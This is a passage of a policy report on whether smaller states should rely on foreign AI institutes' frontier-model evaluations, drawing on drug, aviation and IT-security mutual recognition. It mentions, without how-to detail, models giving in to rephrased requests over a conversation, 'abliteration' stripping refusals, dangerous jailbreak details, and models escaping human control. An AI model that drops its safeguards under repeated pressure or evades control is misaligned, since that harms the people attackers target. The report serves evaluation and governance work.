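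In the same pilot, the full EMA report built trust because regulators could see how deep the review had gone. Access to such reports also influences whom regulators rely on. Skerritt and colleagues say that the EMA has become the main choice partly because unredacted FDA reports are hard to get and few Japanese ones have been translated. In South Africa, reliance cut approval times by 68% in one internal study, but assessors sometimes could not get unredacted reports, and the public versions often left out how the foreign regulator had reached its decision, according to *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance*.

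A small regulator can also become one that others rely on. Singapore's regulator became a WHO-Listed Authority after the WHO assessed its systems and performance. Nine other authorities, including those of Australia, Britain and Switzerland, now use it as a reference, according to *From benchmarking to global leadership*.

### Aircraft: accepting a design from abroad

Aviation authorities rely on each other more heavily than drug regulators do, because very few countries design large airliners. The authority in the designer's home country, such as America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for Boeing, checks the design against its safety rules and issues a type certificate. Other countries can accept that certificate directly, as many small states do, or validate it and issue their own.

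The manufacturer and the first authority brief the validating authority on the design. The validating authority then identifies and examines features that are new or unusual and places where its own rules differ, and accepts the first authority's findings on the rest. Under a US-EU agreement that took effect in 2011, each side accepts many simple approvals without any technical review and limits its questions on the others to an agreed list of subjects. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states oversee safety.

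The Boeing 737 MAX showed how relying on another regulator's review can fail. The FAA certified the first version in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it soon afterwards. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing's safety assessment had not put an MCAS fault in the most dangerous category, so a foreign authority that concentrated on the riskiest new features had little reason to examine it. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people, and in both the software had acted on false sensor readings.

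The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In October 2019, a panel that the FAA had convened with experts from nine other aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Every authority that accepted the American certificate had in effect accepted a part of Boeing's assessment that the FAA had not properly checked. A government that relies on an AI institute's review takes a similar risk wherever the institute relied on the developer's assessment.

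After the second MAX crash, the authorities that had deferred to the FAA on the aircraft's design grounded it before the FAA did. China grounded it on 11 March 2019, the day after the crash in Ethiopia, and EASA did so on 12 March. The FAA maintained that it had no basis for a grounding until 13 March, when it grounded the aircraft too, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. The other authorities could act first because each controls which aircraft fly in its own airspace. They also had little need for technical analysis, since two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months.

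EASA then did its own review before it let the MAX return. It examined the flight controls as a whole, not just MCAS, and used its own test pilots and simulator sessions. The FAA cleared the aircraft on 18 November 2020. EASA cleared it ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021, with some different conditions. For example, EASA explicitly allowed pilots to silence a warning device that could go off falsely and distract them, and temporarily barred the autopilot from certain high-precision landings. China did not approve the changes until December 2021.

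Validation continued after the MAX crashes, but authorities became more careful about what they accepted. EASA said it would examine safety-critical parts of American designs more closely. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees and required companies to disclose more about safety-critical systems. EASA could take on more of the work because it already had engineers and test pilots, mostly for reviewing Airbus aircraft. A small state that had simply accepted the FAA's certificate could ground the MAX just as quickly, but it could hardly have checked the repair itself, so it had to choose which large authority to follow.

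### IT security: a certificate that thirty countries accept

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of IT products, such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A vendor states what its product is meant to protect and how, then pays a licensed laboratory to test those claims. A national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which dates from 1998, around thirty countries accept certificates from one another. A little more than half of them issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. Britain helped found the arrangement but stopped issuing certificates in 2019, so even a country with strong technical agencies may find it more sensible to rely on other countries' certificates.

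When a country wants to start issuing certificates, experts from other members follow real evaluations there and check both the laboratory's technical work and the national body's supervision. Members repeat these checks about every five years. The AI institutes have mostly compared final scores. The members' checks are more demanding because the experts can see how the evaluators handled a doubtful result.

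Even so, members narrowed the arrangement in 2014. The Common Criteria have seven levels of thoroughness, and members had accepted certificates up to level 4. Since then they have accepted most certificates only up to level 2. They accept certificates up to level 4 only if the laboratory has tested the product against a shared profile, a detailed set of requirements and tests that governments, vendors and laboratories have written together for one type of product, such as a network firewall.

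The old levels measured how thoroughly a laboratory had examined a product, not how secure the product was. Vendors chose which claims to have tested, and laboratories in different countries could interpret the same level differently, so two firewalls with level 4 certificates might have gone through different tests. Evaluations were also slow and expensive, and vendors were sometimes selling a newer version by the time the certificate arrived. The United States had already begun replacing the general levels with standard requirements for each type of product. Members therefore kept recognition where they could agree on exactly what the laboratory should do, and reduced it where the result depended more on the evaluator's judgement.

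A smaller group of European countries have continued to accept one another's higher-level security evaluations, though for fewer products. They do so particularly for smart cards, where their laboratories had long experience and shared detailed methods.

Careful security certification can also miss a serious flaw. In 2017 Czech researchers and their colleagues found that certain Infineon chips generated weak encryption keys, which let an attacker work out a secret key from the public one. Laboratories had tested some of these chips at level 5 or above. Estonia used them in its national identity cards, and in November 2017 it suspended the digital certificates on about 760,000 cards until their holders had updated them. Estonia could rely on a security certification instead of testing the chip itself, but it still needed people who understood the flaw and could replace the keys.

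### Six conditions, and how frontier models compare

The table lists the conditions that regulators in all three fields have found they need before they defer, though IT security only partly meets some of them.

| Condition | Medicines | Aircraft | IT security |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence behind the review | Company supplies the dossier and foreign reports | Manufacturer and first authority brief the validator | Public certification report; members see more in peer checks |
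| Reviewers that others have checked | WHO assessments; lists of accepted regulators | UN audits; bilateral agreements | Peer checks about every five years |
| A stable, identifiable product | Same composition and form | Approved design; changes need approval | Certificate covers one version |
| Agreed methods | International guidelines | Similar safety rules, with known differences | Shared profiles for types of product |
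| A local decision before use | Required | Required | Only if the buyer demands a certificate |
| A right to refuse or withdraw | Regulator can reject or suspend | Authority can ground the aircraft | Buyer can refuse; member can leave |

AI institutes share much less than drug regulators do. A foreign government can usually read the published summary of AISI's tests, but not the full logs or the developer's documents, and CAISI has stopped publishing its safety reports. Drug regulators partly avoid the confidentiality problem because the company itself gives the foreign assessment to the next regulator. An AI developer could in principle do the same with AISI's report. But a leaked drug dossier mainly harms the company that owns it, while a criminal could use a leaked report on a frontier model to learn how to get past its safeguards, so some redaction would be justified even between allies.

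MHRA's ban on second-hand reliance would also be useful for AI, because people can leave out a test's limits when they repeat its results, as APRA did in its speech about Mythos.

No AI institute is known to have had anything like the peer checks of the Common Criteria. The Network's joint exercises are the nearest equivalent, and they exposed faults such as Singapore's wrongly low maths score. But they tested how institutes handle public or shared tasks, not confidential reviews with a deadline and a developer that controls access. Close allies could observe a confidential review, but this would be difficult for a state without cleared staff.

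**The product.** Frontier models change too fast for most existing procedures. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview about a month apart, and even MHRA's faster route takes 60 days. A developer can also change the safeguards, tools or computing budget without changing the underlying model. Regulators in the other fields decide which changes are small enough for the old review to stand, and MHRA's list of complications is a good example. Nobody yet knows how to make that decision reliably for AI, because a modest amount of extra training or better tools can change what a model can do. Open-weight models do better on this condition, since two governments can at least confirm that they have the same file.

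Aviation and medicines regulators have refined shared standards over decades and still sometimes disagree. AI testers have only one joint guide, which covers automated question sets but not agents or safeguards. The Common Criteria members faced a milder version of this problem in 2014 and narrowed what they accepted from each other. By the same reasoning, governments could now rely fairly confidently on each other's results from standard question sets. They would have to treat a finding about an agent's hacking ability as expert evidence to examine, much as a validating authority examines an unusual feature of an aircraft.

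Frontier models differ most from medicines and aircraft in that most governments cannot block their use until a review is finished. A medicine stays off the market until the local regulator approves it, so relying on a foreign review mainly gets it to patients sooner. People in many countries can use a new AI model on the day of release. If a government takes three months to study a foreign review, its hospitals and ministries go without advice during that time, while their staff and any attackers are already using the model.

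The Swiss figures show that Article 13 gives Switzerland a fairly quick answer, but long after the EU has had one. That delay is tolerable when the product is not yet on sale. For a frontier model, a government needs something closer to a Type A review in Orbis or a shared review in Access, where the second regulator starts work at about the same time as the first. That requires early access to the model, which developers control and Washington may restrict. IT security is a better parallel for governments that can't get early access. A ministry can refuse to buy a model until it has read a credible foreign review, even if everyone else in the country is free to use it.

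**The right to withdraw.** China and the EU could ground the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 because they had kept that power when they accepted the American certificate, and because the two crashes were public knowledge. AI incidents are harder to see. Foreign governments have no right to the reports that developers file in California, and an attack may leave no sign of which model the attacker used.

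Withdrawing a model that runs on a company's own servers is technically easy, as Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed. But the suspension followed an American order, and a small state may have no legal power to issue one. It could still tell its ministries to stop using the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a government that had relied on a mistaken review of one could only limit official use and strengthen its defences.

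## When does deferring serve a smaller state better than testing for itself?

A small state that relies on a foreign review of a frontier model saves money but may miss a problem that its own testers would have found. Its own review is worth paying for only if it is likely to find something serious that the foreign one missed and the state can act on the finding in time.

### What a second review is worth

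Suppose a foreign institute reviews a model and a smaller state is deciding whether to review it too. The second review has an expected benefit of

p × (1 − q) × r × e × L

from which the state must subtract the cost of the review and of any delay it causes. Here p is the chance that the model has a serious problem, and q is the chance that the foreign institute finds the problem and tells the state. The chance that the national review finds a problem the state has not heard about from abroad is r. The share of the harm that the state can then prevent is e, and L is the loss if nobody acts.

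Nobody has measured these quantities for a frontier model, so the numbers here are illustrative. If p = 0.05 and q = 0.8, there is a 1% chance that the model has a serious problem the foreign review misses. If r = 0.3, e = 0.5 and L = $2 billion, the national review finds 30% of such problems and the state can then prevent half of the $2 billion loss, so the national review is worth $3 million.

If the foreign government withholds half of what its testers find, q falls to 0.4 and the benefit triples to $9 million. If instead the danger lies in local languages or local computer systems, which national testers know better, r might double to 0.6, which would raise the benefit to $6 million.

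The $9 million is probably too low, because the problems the state has not heard about now include some that the foreign testers found but withheld. These are likely to be easier to find than the ones the testers missed. If the national review would catch 60% of the withheld problems and 30% of the missed ones, r rises to 0.5 and the benefit rises to $15 million.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If the national testers wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, and each false alarm costs $20 million because hospitals and ministries stop using a good tool, the expected cost is about $1 million, a third of the benefit in the first example. The formula also leaves out the skills that officials gain by testing and the value of the results to other countries, which both favour testing. Because it multiplies five guesses, a tenfold error in the estimated loss produces a tenfold error in the answer.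 The formula is a poor guide to setting a budget, but it shows which conditions matter most.

### Capacity

*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian-language article published by Delo in November 2026, puts the American testing centre's annual budget at $15 million and AISI's at almost $90 million. The first figure is somewhat higher than the Associated Press's. A state that ran an institute on $15 million and reviewed five models a year would pay $3 million per review, so it would just break even in the first example. With AISI's budget, it would have to review thirty models a year to break even.

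A small state that spends $15 million may still not have a 30% chance of finding what AISI missed. Most small states have nobody with classified knowledge of weapons, so for weapons risks that chance, r, could be close to zero however much they spend on computers.

When a state tests a model itself, computing often costs less than staff. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a March 2026 estimate from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company cost about £65. Newer models that keep improving over 100 million tokens will cost more to test. The state also has to pay the people who build the simulation and read the logs.

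*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in twelve African evaluation projects. A South African team tested how well models recognise sentiment in local languages, using university hardware and some rented computing, with no outside funding. In another project, hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a test of AI on fetal ultrasound, but researchers in Barcelona designed the test and analysed the results. That study ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so the hospitals mainly lacked expertise, institutional support and a say in the design, rather than hardware. Testing whether a model can break into a network is harder, but a state can run useful smaller tests without a supercomputer.

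### Access

A second review is worth more when foreign findings stop arriving, but the state may then be unable to carry one out. If Washington keeps a model from AISI, as it asked developers to do in September 2026, a smaller state is unlikely to get the model either. Both q and r then fall, and if r reaches zero, the second review is worth nothing. The $9 million case applies mainly when a foreign institute has tested the model but not shared its findings, and the state has some access of its own.

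Small states seldom get access to models before release, even when the US government doesn't intervene. Adan and colleagues found no African project that documented access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a proprietary one, so the projects' evidence came too late to affect a model's release.

Open-weight models are the exception because any government with the right equipment can test them. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, published a few days before that deadline. On a 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. To check such a result, a government would need a similar simulation and enough hardware to run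 a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A small state might reasonably accept the British and American figures and spend its money on a question the assessment did not cover.

### Leverage over the developer

A finding is useful only to a state that can act on it, and many states have little power over developers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. This may change, since Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding obligations in the sample.

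In the first example, cutting e from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the value of the second review from $3 million to $600,000. The foreign review also loses value, because the state can do just as little with its findings. Raising e from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the foreign findings alone worth $8 million more per model, which is more than twice the value of the second review. A state with weak defences and little power over developers will often gain more by improving either of these than by testing models itself.

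A small state can achieve some of that improvement. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, distinguish developer states, where companies build the models, from deployer states, where businesses adapt them for particular uses. They argue that a deployer state can enforce rules on local businesses without foreign help, and that many smaller firms are easier to regulate than a few very large ones. If a foreign review shows that a model leaks personal data, the state can order its clinics to stop entering patient records into it, even if the developer ignores the state.

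A smaller state can also repair its own systems. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that attackers using AI have so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as old software and default passwords. But they also describe how OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw while breaking into Hugging Face's systems, so good maintenance won't stop every attack.

Influencing the developer is much harder. Lancieri's *AI regulation* sets out a simple game in which a government regulates, a company either adapts its product or tries to escape the rule, and the government then accepts the evasion or extends its rules across borders. A state with a small market is poorly placed to extend its rules, because the company can leave. Hacker and colleagues conclude that deployer states can influence developers only by acting together, and favour international standards bodies, where each national member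 usually has one vote.

Others want to use buying power more directly. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. Governments have shown some interest in joint action. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a statement by 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, that called for measures to control frontier models. The statement was a call to action and did not commit anyone to closing a market.

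The writer Anton Leicht doubts that such efforts can work. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that international agreements can't bind a US government that treats control over AI development as a strategic necessity, and that other states should concentrate on how people use the models. If he is right, e will stay low for dangers that only the developer can fix and high for those that depend on local use. A smaller state would then have more reason to test how a model behaves in its own schools, banks and hospitals.

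*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model, so even a powerful coalition could do little about one after release. A finding before release might lead the developer to hold the weights back, but a later one mainly helps a state decide which defences to strengthen first.

### Tolerance of risk, trust and local hazards

When two countries tolerate different amounts of risk, the smaller one doesn't necessarily need its own test. If the foreign institute publishes that a model completed an attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the smaller state can apply a stricter threshold to the same figure. If the institute publishes only that it saw no cause for concern, a state that defers to it accepts the foreign threshold without knowing what it is. Asking for the figures would take less work than repeating the review.

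If the foreign institute never looked for the harm, q is zero and the second review is worth five times as much as in the first example. The review would still be worth $3 million if the potential loss were only $400 million.

A British or American institute could test a model thoroughly for biological weapons risks and still tell Kenya nothing about whether the model would write a convincing scam in Kiswahili. In the Network's 2025 tests of agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Adan and colleagues examined three African projects on multilingual safety and found that only the Kenyan one introduced risks defined from an African setting.

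The foreign institute may also have tested for the harm with an automated grader that works badly in the local language. In the agent tests, automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Yet in the Network's earlier multilingual exercise, automated and human graders disagreed on no more than 5% of Kiswahili answers. A grader's good record on written answers is therefore weak evidence of how well it will grade agents, and a Kenyan official would have reason to check a sample by hand whenever the type of test changed.

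Distrust of the foreign reviewer also lowers q, because the state will ignore some true warnings. The simplest remedy is to compare the findings of reviewers with different interests, if more than one has tested the model. A targeted test can also help. If the state repeats one public part of the foreign review and gets the same result, it has better reason to believe the parts it can't repeat.

### Speed

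A state's own review causes costly delay only if the state waits for the results before acting. Suppose the foreign institute warns that a model has a new hacking ability, and the state tests the model for a month before issuing its own advice. If the wait lowers the share of harm the state can prevent from 50% to 40%, it loses $8 million on average per model, well over the $3 million it gains from its own review. The state should pass on the warning first and test afterwards.

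Waiting makes more sense for purchases. A ministry that has not yet bought a model loses only the benefits of using it in the meantime, and can include a test in its purchasing timetable. A quick automated round of testing takes AISI one to two weeks, which would not noticeably delay most government purchases.

### Why evaluation is worth sharing at all

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) uses four factors to decide which parts of AI policy governments should handle together. The factors are whether harm may cross borders, whether companies may take advantage of laxer rules elsewhere, whether governments may differ in their capacity to govern, and whether their rules or systems may need to work together. The paper compares nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from cooperation on model evaluations, but low or mixed benefits in areas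 such as data privacy and bias mitigation.

Governments have good reasons to share evaluations of frontier models. Attackers anywhere can use the same model, so one country's finding about the model's hacking ability is relevant to many others. A developer that dislikes one country's strict testing can launch elsewhere. Few states can test models themselves, and results are easier to use if institutes measure the same things in similar ways.

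These factors support cooperation in general, but they don't show whether a small state should defer, share the work or pay into a joint institute. The case for cooperation is weaker on bias, which is consistent with the argument for some local testing, because what counts as an unfair or insulting answer varies from country to country.

### The case against deference

Two institutes that use the same methods tend to miss the same problems. If each finds half of all serious problems, together they find 75% when their misses are independent. If both find the same half, the total stays at 50% and the second institute's testing adds nothing. Deferring can also pass on oversights, as it did to the aviation authorities that accepted the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX.

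One such blind spot may already be common. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a paper Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, which argues that single-prompt tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A model might refuse a dangerous request at first, then help after the user has rephrased it several times. Two institutes that ran the same single-prompt tests would both miss this and reach the same wrong conclusion. The risk may grow as institutes adopt the same tools. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AI safety organisations around the world now use AISI's tools.

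This objection applies equally to a national review that copies the foreign one. A state can learn more from a small test that differs from AISI's than from a large one that repeats it. Testers could still share rules for grading and reporting, which make results comparable, while varying the scenarios and the ways they question the model.

Deferring invites free riding, because every state would like somebody else to pay for testing. Suppose ten states would each gain $3 million from a further review that costs $5 million. None would pay for it alone, although together they would gain $30 million. If they all wait for Britain's AISI to test models, the world gets fewer reviews than it should, and they all lose their information at once when AISI loses access to a model.

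Britain already pays a large share of the cost of testing frontier models. According to Delo, American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, yet the budget of Britain's AISI is about six times that of its American counterpart, which also gets help from other agencies. Much of AISI's work is testing foreign products, and other countries can read what it publishes.

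A small state can avoid free riding without building a full institute. It can help pay for a joint one, as LaForge and Orr suggest in their proposal for shared testing facilities, or provide something the large testers lack. Kenya's fraud tasks probably added more to the agent exercise than another run of a British hacking test would have. If ten states each bought a cheap copy of AISI's review instead, together they would spend more and learn less.

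A state that never tests a model may lose the ability to judge other countries' tests. An official who has run such tests knows to ask how many attempts the testers made, when they stopped each attempt and whether a person checked the grading. Without such officials, a government may repeat a foreign headline figure without its caveats, or fail to notice that a newer model has made the figure obsolete.

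Taking part in joint exercises is not always enough to keep these skills. Adan and colleagues coded what each Network member did in the three exercises and found no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model. Both translated prompts, graded answers and wrote analyses. In the agent exercise, four institutes besides the leaders had a substantial part in the design, and Kenya was the only one of the four that did not run models itself. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Kenya and Canada were denied the chance or chose other work, and the reports may not record everything they did. In the African projects, teams that designed a test without controlling the computing and model access it needed were never more than partly independent, which suggests why running the models matters.

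The best argument against full deference is that a state loses expertise, which the formula omits because it covers one model at a time. If practice in testing helped officials act on foreign warnings well enough to raise e from 0.5 to 0.52, that alone would be worth $1.6 million for every later model. A small team could provide that practice if it ran tests regularly. Hacker and colleagues suggest that deployer states may find it easier to hire people who understand how businesses use models than people who can assess the developers, because a few rich companies compete less for the first group.

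A state that defers relies on a testing institute that is part of another government, and Lancieri argues that countries and companies use AI regulation strategically to protect their own interests. The White House wanted to test first for American security, and CAISI, which openly advocates for American interests, helped assess Kimi K3, a Chinese competitor to American models. AISI's involvement makes a slanted result less likely, though Britain is a close American ally. The two institutes also noted limits that a biased reviewer might have left out. They tested the American models with some safeguards turned off that stay on for ordinary users, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

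A foreign institute is more likely to protect its country's interests by keeping quiet than by publishing false figures, which others could expose. A small state should therefore worry most about what the institute doesn't test or doesn't share. Testing at home doesn't remove political pressure, since a government that wants a developer to build a data centre may not welcome bad news about that developer's model.

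### Deferring, testing alone, or a targeted test

The table compares a state's choices by the expected loss prevented per model, minus the cost of testing, under the illustrative figures used so far. A full national review costs $3 million and finds 60% of the problems that the foreign institute found and 30% of those the institute missed. Where local hazards matter, it finds 60% of both. A targeted test costs $300,000 and is generally half as likely as the full review to find a problem. Where local hazards matter, however, it finds 50% of the problems the institute missed, because the testers aim it at those hazards.

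| Choice | First example | Half of foreign findings withheld | Local hazards matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deference | $40m | $20m | $40m |
| Full independence, ignoring the foreign review | $24m | $24m | $27m |
| Full national review as well as the foreign one | $40m | $32m | $43m |
| Deference plus a targeted test | $41.2m | $27.2m | $44.7m |

Full independence does badly because the state ignores free information from a foreign government that tests better. It beats full deference only when the foreign government withholds a lot of that information. Even then, the state would do better to use whatever it receives.

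The targeted test does slightly better than the other choices in the first example, but the numbers are invented, so that lead is too small to mean much. Its lead is larger when local hazards matter. When foreign findings are withheld, a full national review is the best choice if the state can get the model. If it can't, the last two choices are no better than full deference and cost more.

A state can often run a targeted test for local hazards without special access, because people in the country will use the public version of the model. Kenya's institute could test whether that version writes scams in Kiswahili, with native speakers grading the answers. If the model refused all 300 requests in a representative sample, it would probably comply with fewer than 1% of such requests in general. Even that rate could be too high if scammers send thousands of requests a day, so the institute would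 need to decide before testing what result would change its advice to banks or phone companies.

The same team could spend part of its time repeating a public foreign test on an open-weight model, to learn the method and check its own equipment. This would keep some expertise in the country at a modest cost. The state would still not know whether an unreleased model can help someone build a weapon, and a small state will usually have to rely on somebody else to find that out.

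## How could a formal arrangement for sharing and accepting reviews work?

A small state that relies on AISI today depends on the goodwill of AISI, the developers and the US government. A formal arrangement would replace some of this goodwill with promises about who tests a model, who gets the results and what happens if a party breaks them. The United States and China, which host most frontier developers, have little reason to invite foreign scrutiny. Smaller states would gain from a formal arrangement but have less to offer in return.

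### Certifying regulators instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models. States would agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI, and the body would check whether each state met them. National regulators would continue to oversee the companies. The proposal draws on aviation, shipping and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that assesses countries' controls on money laundering.

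States would enforce certification through trade restrictions. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialised hardware.

Inspecting national regulators would be easier than running an international body that reviewed every model. Few states host frontier developers, so inspectors would have a handful of regulators to check instead of a new model every few weeks. Most company secrets could also stay in the home state. The inspections would help small states decide whose reviews to trust, which they can hardly do alone. These states would still need to look at individual reviews, because a respected regulator can make a serious mistake, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

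The United States has no federal regulator of frontier models, so it would have to create one and then let foreigners judge it. It would do this only if staying out cost more. Suppose, using invented figures, that it earns $500 billion a year from exports that contain AI and expects the standards to cost it $40 billion. If certified states buy 2% of those exports, they can threaten only $10 billion, and the United States would stay out. If they buy 30%, they can threaten $150 billion, and joining would cost less than staying out. This is why smaller states could not start such a scheme without the EU or another large market. The threat to withhold hardware would also be weak, since American companies design most of the specialised chips.

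The ban would hurt smaller states before it achieved anything, because their companies would lose products that contain American AI. These states would also risk the kind of retaliation that President Trump threatened against the EU over its fines.

### Specialists, secrets and stages

A 2025 plan would instead build on the Network by having its members specialise. This has partly happened already, since Singapore led much of the Network's work on languages and Britain led the cyber tests. Specialisation suits smaller states because each can contribute one skill and receive results in other fields. It also requires little of the United States, which would not have to submit to inspection.

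The weakness of relying on specialists is that each one still needs access to the model. If Britain alone covered cyber and did not review a model, as happened with Mythos 5.1, no other member could fill the gap quickly. There would also be no other institute to catch a lone specialist's mistakes. Having two institutes in each field would reduce both problems but duplicate some work. Weapons tests would still have to stay with the few states that have the necessary secret knowledge.

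Thurnherr sorts the British and American institutes' information into what they should share with the other institutes, what they should withhold and what they should consider case by case, according to the benefits and risks of sharing it. She argues from the two institutes' own interests and lets domestic priorities influence the doubtful cases. That makes the scheme easier for Britain and the United States to accept, but a small state can't count on getting the findings it most needs. Thurnherr also says that institutes should keep monitoring the factors behind each choice, because these change. For example, details of a jailbreak are dangerous while it works, but other testers can learn from them once the developer has fixed it.

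The World Internet Conference's 2026 report proposes that governments first share methods, then test jointly, and finally move to mutual recognition. This order makes sense because each stage produces evidence about whether the next is safe. Some kinds of test can move through the stages faster than others. The Network already has a shared method and joint results for standard question sets, but no agreed method for testing agents.

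Mutual recognition may be the wrong goal, since few governments make decisions about frontier models that others could recognise. It would also be politically difficult. China is outside the Network and might welcome a gradual way into joint testing, but the US government is unlikely to accept a Chinese review of a model that could attack American systems. A small state that uses Chinese open models could benefit from joint tests with Chinese institutes without mutual recognition.

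### Who signed the Paris declaration?

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments, developers and researchers that ended with the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Published lists of the governments that signed it differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

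The number of endorsers is probably six. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told reporters on 10 November that the government was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach. *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*, from the Egyptian news site elbalad.news, also reports that Japan decided not to sign, although Global News counts it among the endorsers. For Britain, *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records only that Andy Burnham joined the call.

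Somebody probably mistook the list of attendees for the list of signatories. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the French presidency's list of the heads of state and government who attended. Adding France to it produces exactly the nine names on the Dutch list. There is no separate confirmation that Sierra Leone signed, and the text remains open to new signatories.

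The lists of companies differ only in that the Canadian one includes Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. Both include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

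### What the signatories promised

The governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework, with shared standards and tools, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape human control. They also said the Network can help make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions".

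The most useful promise for a smaller state is to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. The repository could hold red-teaming protocols, testing tools, risk assessments and stress test results. A good format would require testers to state how many attempts they made, where they stopped each one and whether the simulation had defenders. Officials would then be less likely to repeat a finding without its limitations, as Australia's bank supervisor did with AISI's Mythos result.

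No one is required to run the repository yet, and the signatories set no date for opening it. They also did not define "non-sensitive", so a developer could publish its reassuring results and hold back the rest. A list of every model tested, including those with no public findings, would reveal such gaps. The larger problem is that the United States did not sign and Britain apparently did not either, so their AI institutes, which have the most experience testing unreleased models, have not promised to contribute.

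Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". An American developer could plausibly argue that letting the US government test first is one of those arrangements. The companies also agreed to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, when several of the 2026 incidents began. They acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's trained refusals, in open-weight models, but did not promise a remedy.

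The third set of promises concerns warnings. Signatories agreed on the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones. So far they have agreed only on "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Such a mechanism could help small states, which can't see the reports that developers file in California. Governments also committed to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, who could tell a foreign government what neither the developer nor its home state wants to share.

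Critics focused on enforcement. Stanciuc reports that the text contains no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but that it would not work without regulators to follow up. The French and Dutch versions of the text list "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not.

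The criticism is fair, but a repository could work without penalties if enough institutes used it. A better early test of the declaration is whether a developer or institute has published anything in the new format by its next major model.

### Britain's compact and the American objection

Burnham wants to go further than Paris. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, he said Britain could be an "honest broker" and help draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to LBC. On 30 November he called the intended agreement the "Manchester Compact" and promised to put it at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

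10 Downing Street lists four guardrails for the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami meeting where Trump hands over the G20 presidency. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

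The guardrail on independent experts is the most important one for sharing reviews, but it leaves open who would choose the experts and whether other countries would accept their findings. Many of the states most likely to rely on those findings will have little say in the compact. New Zealand, Norway, Singapore and Switzerland are not G20 members, and Kenya is represented only through the African Union.

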